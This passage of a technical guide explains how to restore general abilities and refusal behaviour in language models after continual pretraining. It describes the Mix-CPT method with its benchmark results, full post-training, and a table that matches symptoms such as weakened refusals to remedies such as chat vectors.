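If the adapted base itself has lost abilities, redoing the continual pretraining more gently may help more than any repair. In *Mix-CPT*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) mixed general example answers into the raw pretraining text, without a chat template, and used self-distillation, in which the original base model acts as a teacher for its own further training.

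A teacher that was not trained on the new text will often give the highest score to the wrong next token, so the group swaps that score with the correct token's score. For example, if the original model gives "Paris" a score of 5, "Lyon" 3 and "Nice" 1, but the next word in the text is "Lyon", the target gives "Lyon" 5 and "Paris" 3 and leaves "Nice" at 1. The model learns the new fact while keeping most of its old preferences among tokens. The full loss is a weighted sum of the usual next-token loss and the distance from this target.

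The table gives average scores over tests of general facts, mathematics, code, and English and Chinese exam questions. Before training, Llama 3 8B scored 45.9 and Qwen2 7B scored 56.0.

| Training text | Llama 3 8B, plain | Llama 3 8B, Mix-CPT | Qwen2 7B, plain | Qwen2 7B, Mix-CPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 45.6 | 47.9 | 51.1 | 56.6 |
| Mathematics | 43.6 | 48.0 | 52.2 | 55.6 |
| Code | 44.3 | 47.6 | 49.6 | 55.7 |

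Plain training on code lowered Llama's code score from 42.3 to 35.6. At least half of Mix-CPT's advantage came from mixing in the example answers, and self-distillation added between 0.2 and 2.1 points. A team that lacks the resources to run a second model during training can therefore get much of the benefit from the mixing alone. In the adaptation of Llama to medicine, self-distillation on half of the data worked about as well as on all of it.

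This is one of the few remedies that researchers tested directly on continual pretraining, with 0.7 to 4 billion tokens of raw text, but they did not measure refusal or add a chat vector. A base model that has already seen many answered questions may need a weaker vector than usual, so the developer should test a range of strengths again.

The most expensive remedy is to repeat post-training on the adapted base. Jiang and colleagues used public data to post-train Llama 3 8B, both with and without continual pretraining, first on 326,000 example answers and then on 64,000 pairs of better and worse answers. On MT-Bench (out of 100 here), the model scored 69.6 without continual pretraining and between 66.5 and 70.9 with it. Meta's own chat model scored 80.4. Most of the gap therefore comes from the quality of Meta's post-training, which a chat vector lets a developer reuse, and little from the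 continual pretraining.

These experiments tested fields of knowledge in English. Full post-training in a target language has worked for models such as Jais 3 in Arabic and GaMS3 in Slovene, but no comparison in that setting is as well controlled. Full post-training is still the best choice when the donor never learned the behaviour, for example refusing to help with a fraud common in one country. The developer can start from the transplanted model, as in the ELO recipe, so that the new data only has to teach what the chat vector didn't transfer.

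### Matching the symptom to the remedy

| Symptom | What to try | Tested after |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses well, but in English | Fine-tune on answers in the target language, then add a weaker chat vector | Continual pretraining |
| Refuses too rarely in the right language | Lower β or mix in the chat model, then strengthen the refusal direction | Mostly fine-tuning |
| Refuses plain requests but gives in to attacks | Strengthen the refusal direction | Fine-tuning |
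| Follows instructions badly after learning a new task | Mix in the chat model, or retrain the task with GIFT | Fine-tuning |
| Loses its refusals whenever someone trains it further | Put tailored refusals in the last stage, or distil from a model with safety pretraining | Fine-tuning |
| Has lost mathematics, code or general knowledge | Repeat continual pretraining with example answers and self-distillation | Continual pretraining |
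| Lacks a behaviour that the donor lacks too | Collect examples and repeat post-training in the target language | Continual pretraining, without a controlled comparison |
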